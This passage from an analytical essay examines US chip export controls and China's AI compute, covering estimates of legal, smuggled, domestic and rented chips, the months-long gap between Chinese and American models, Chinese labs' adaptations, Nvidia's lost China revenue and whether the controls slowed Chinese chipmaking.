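| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
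| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

China's total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide, and about two-thirds of it came from foreign chips. Sales figures for legal purchases are fairly reliable, but the rental figure depends on partial records of data center projects and a guess at how many went unnoticed.

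A second ChinaTalk writer estimated the total from the computing China's models would need for training and use, and also got about 2.8 million. A reader pointed out a Chinese official's figure of 1.59 million petaflops for the end of 2025. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. However, the official may have counted different equipment.

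### The gap in models

Testers usually measure how far a Chinese model lags by finding when an American model first did equally well. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models in April 2026.

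A separate comparison by Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This measures the gap between China and the US less directly, although the leading open models are mostly Chinese. In July, CAISI (2026) judged that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, but that it still lagged behind the leading American models.

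Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded instead that the distance between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". Business Today (2026) reported Stanford's figure of a 2.7 percent American lead in March. This is a difference in score, and even a small one can take months to make up. Stanford's previous index measured the gap with Arena, a website where users choose the better of two answers. If the new figure also comes from Arena, a 2.7 percent lead on a rating of 1,500 means that users prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. These votes can miss large differences on difficult tasks that few users try.

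How Moonshot's Kimi K3 compares with other leading models depends heavily on the test. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models on hacking tests. Moonshot chose its own benchmarks, and the two government institutes tested only one ability. Neither result measures the overall gap, for which the estimates in months are a better guide.

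### Why the two gaps differ

Performance tends to rise by similar steps each time training compute doubles, so a developer with a fifth of the leader's computing power can produce a model that is more than a fifth as good. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance also falls as methods improve, so a follower can match last year's leading model with much less computing power than the leader used.

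Suppose the leading developers use four times as much training compute each year, and better methods triple what each unit of compute achieves. Together, these make training 12 times as effective each year. For a follower with equally good methods, the delay is then:

Delay in years = log(compute disadvantage) ÷ log(12)

| Leader's advantage in training compute | Delay |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months |
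| 5 times | 8 months |
| 10 times | 11 months |
| 25 times | 16 months |

The growth rates are round assumptions, but they show that a fivefold disadvantage can mean a delay of seven or eight months. The disadvantage for one training run can also be smaller than the national one, because a Chinese laboratory can put most of its chips into a single important model, while American companies need many of theirs for customers and experiments. Published research and distillation also help followers.

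Under the formula, a shrinking delay is also not reliable evidence that China is catching up. If frontier progress became twice as fast, the same fivefold disadvantage would produce a delay of only four months.

Much of a chip shortage's effect on a company does not show up in benchmark scores. A laboratory may train an excellent model but have too few chips to serve millions of customers or test many new ideas at once. Tom's Hardware reported that demand had raised the price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR by about 20 percent, and that the company's planned production was still expected to fall short of demand.

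### How Chinese laboratories adapted

Chinese developers have switched to domestic chips faster for running models than for training them. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its V4 model so that the two companies could optimize it for Huawei's Ascend chips, but it didn't offer the same access to Nvidia or AMD. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek's own infrastructure now runs on Ascend. If more laboratories use Ascend chips, Huawei will learn where its software is slow and can fix it, as Nvidia has long done with American developers.

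Publishing model weights also saves laboratories computing power, because customers abroad can run the model on their own chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that the shortage of chips probably encouraged many of the innovations that Chinese laboratories have published. That is plausible for techniques that save memory or arithmetic, but the shortage is a less convincing reason for publishing openly, which also attracts developers and publicity. Meta had no shortage of chips when it published its Llama weights.

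Other laboratories rented chips in data centers abroad. Rented chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate, at more than a third of the total. ChinaTalk doubts that they are much use for large training runs because of the delay in sending data between China and the data center. But the chips in a training run mostly communicate with each other inside one facility, so that delay shouldn't matter much. A reader suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle, which seems more likely.

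BIS's November rule threatens this option. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign chips. Longer gaps would leave it further behind the frontier before each release. If each new model is seven months behind when released, Moonshot would be 13 months behind just before the next release on a six-month cycle, and 19 months behind on a one-year cycle. However, the forecast is for a complete loss of access, and the November rule still allows rentals below its threshold.

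### Nvidia's revenue from China

Nvidia's sales to China grew despite the first rounds of controls. Its annual reports show that revenue from China, including Hong Kong, rose from $7.1 billion in the year to January 2022, before the controls, to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025. Nvidia kept selling chips designed to stay under the limits, and demand for AI was growing fast. Sales elsewhere grew faster, so China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 percent to 13 percent.

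The licensing requirement for the H20 had a much clearer effect. Nvidia's revenue from China fell from $5.5 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $2.8 billion in the next, and some of that came from products other than AI chips. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, even though the US government had allowed sales again. In 2026 Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at zero.

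Huawei gained some of that business. The AI Track puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025 and an expected $12 billion in 2026. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, said in September that Ascend sales in China had passed Nvidia's, though the company acknowledged that data on Nvidia's share was hard to collect (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). Nvidia's loss is also smaller than it appears from its China figures, because Nvidia still makes the sale when a Malaysian data center buys its chips and rents them to a Chinese company.

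### Did the controls slow China down?

Researchers estimate the effects of the controls by comparing Huawei with Nvidia, Chinese output before and after a rule, or actual sales with a hypothetical alternative, but each method leaves out something important. No available study can compare China with an otherwise identical country that faced no controls.

Hugging Face found that the export controls correlated with faster Chinese chip production, but other factors could also have contributed. The first chip rule took effect in October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so demand for AI chips in China would have soared with or without the rule. Beijing had also been subsidizing the chip industry for years, and Chinese universities were training more engineers.

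The Council on Foreign Relations argues for keeping the controls. It estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. This is good evidence that restricting sales keeps computing power out of China in the short term, but the estimate doesn't show how much faster Chinese chipmakers improve when they face no foreign competition. Khawam calculated that the January 2026 cap would allow less than a third of those three million chips.

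The best evidence that controls slowed Chinese chipmaking comes from particular bottlenecks. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia is using for its next chips. Subsidies and talented engineers haven't closed that gap. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made it "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei to compete. Some of the gap would exist anyway, since TSMC was ahead of SMIC before the controls and Intel has also struggled to match TSMC.

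The controls have also pushed Chinese companies toward technology they can still buy. Huawei plans to stack processor layers, which raises the number of transistors without a finer manufacturing process. Most of the machines for bonding the layers are outside the controls. At Besi, a leading Dutch maker of such machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. This increase is consistent with Huawei's plan, but one company's sales are weak evidence of a national shift.

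Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking equipment affect China's self-sufficiency differently. Blocking Nvidia's sales works a little like a Chinese tariff, because it gives Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought a better product. Restrictions on lithography machines and memory make it hard for Huawei to supply those customers. Since August 2025, Beijing has also been steering buyers away from Nvidia, so Huawei's sales are not due to American policy alone.

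The controls have probably both slowed China and strengthened its drive for self-sufficiency, though the slowdown has been easier to see so far. Even the slowdown can take time to appear. The United States restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, but Huawei's stockpile lasted into 2026, so a study of Huawei's 2025 output would have missed much of the effect. The benefits of self-sufficiency may take longer still. Huawei doesn't expect to use stacked processors in its Ascend chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to start using them in its own chips.
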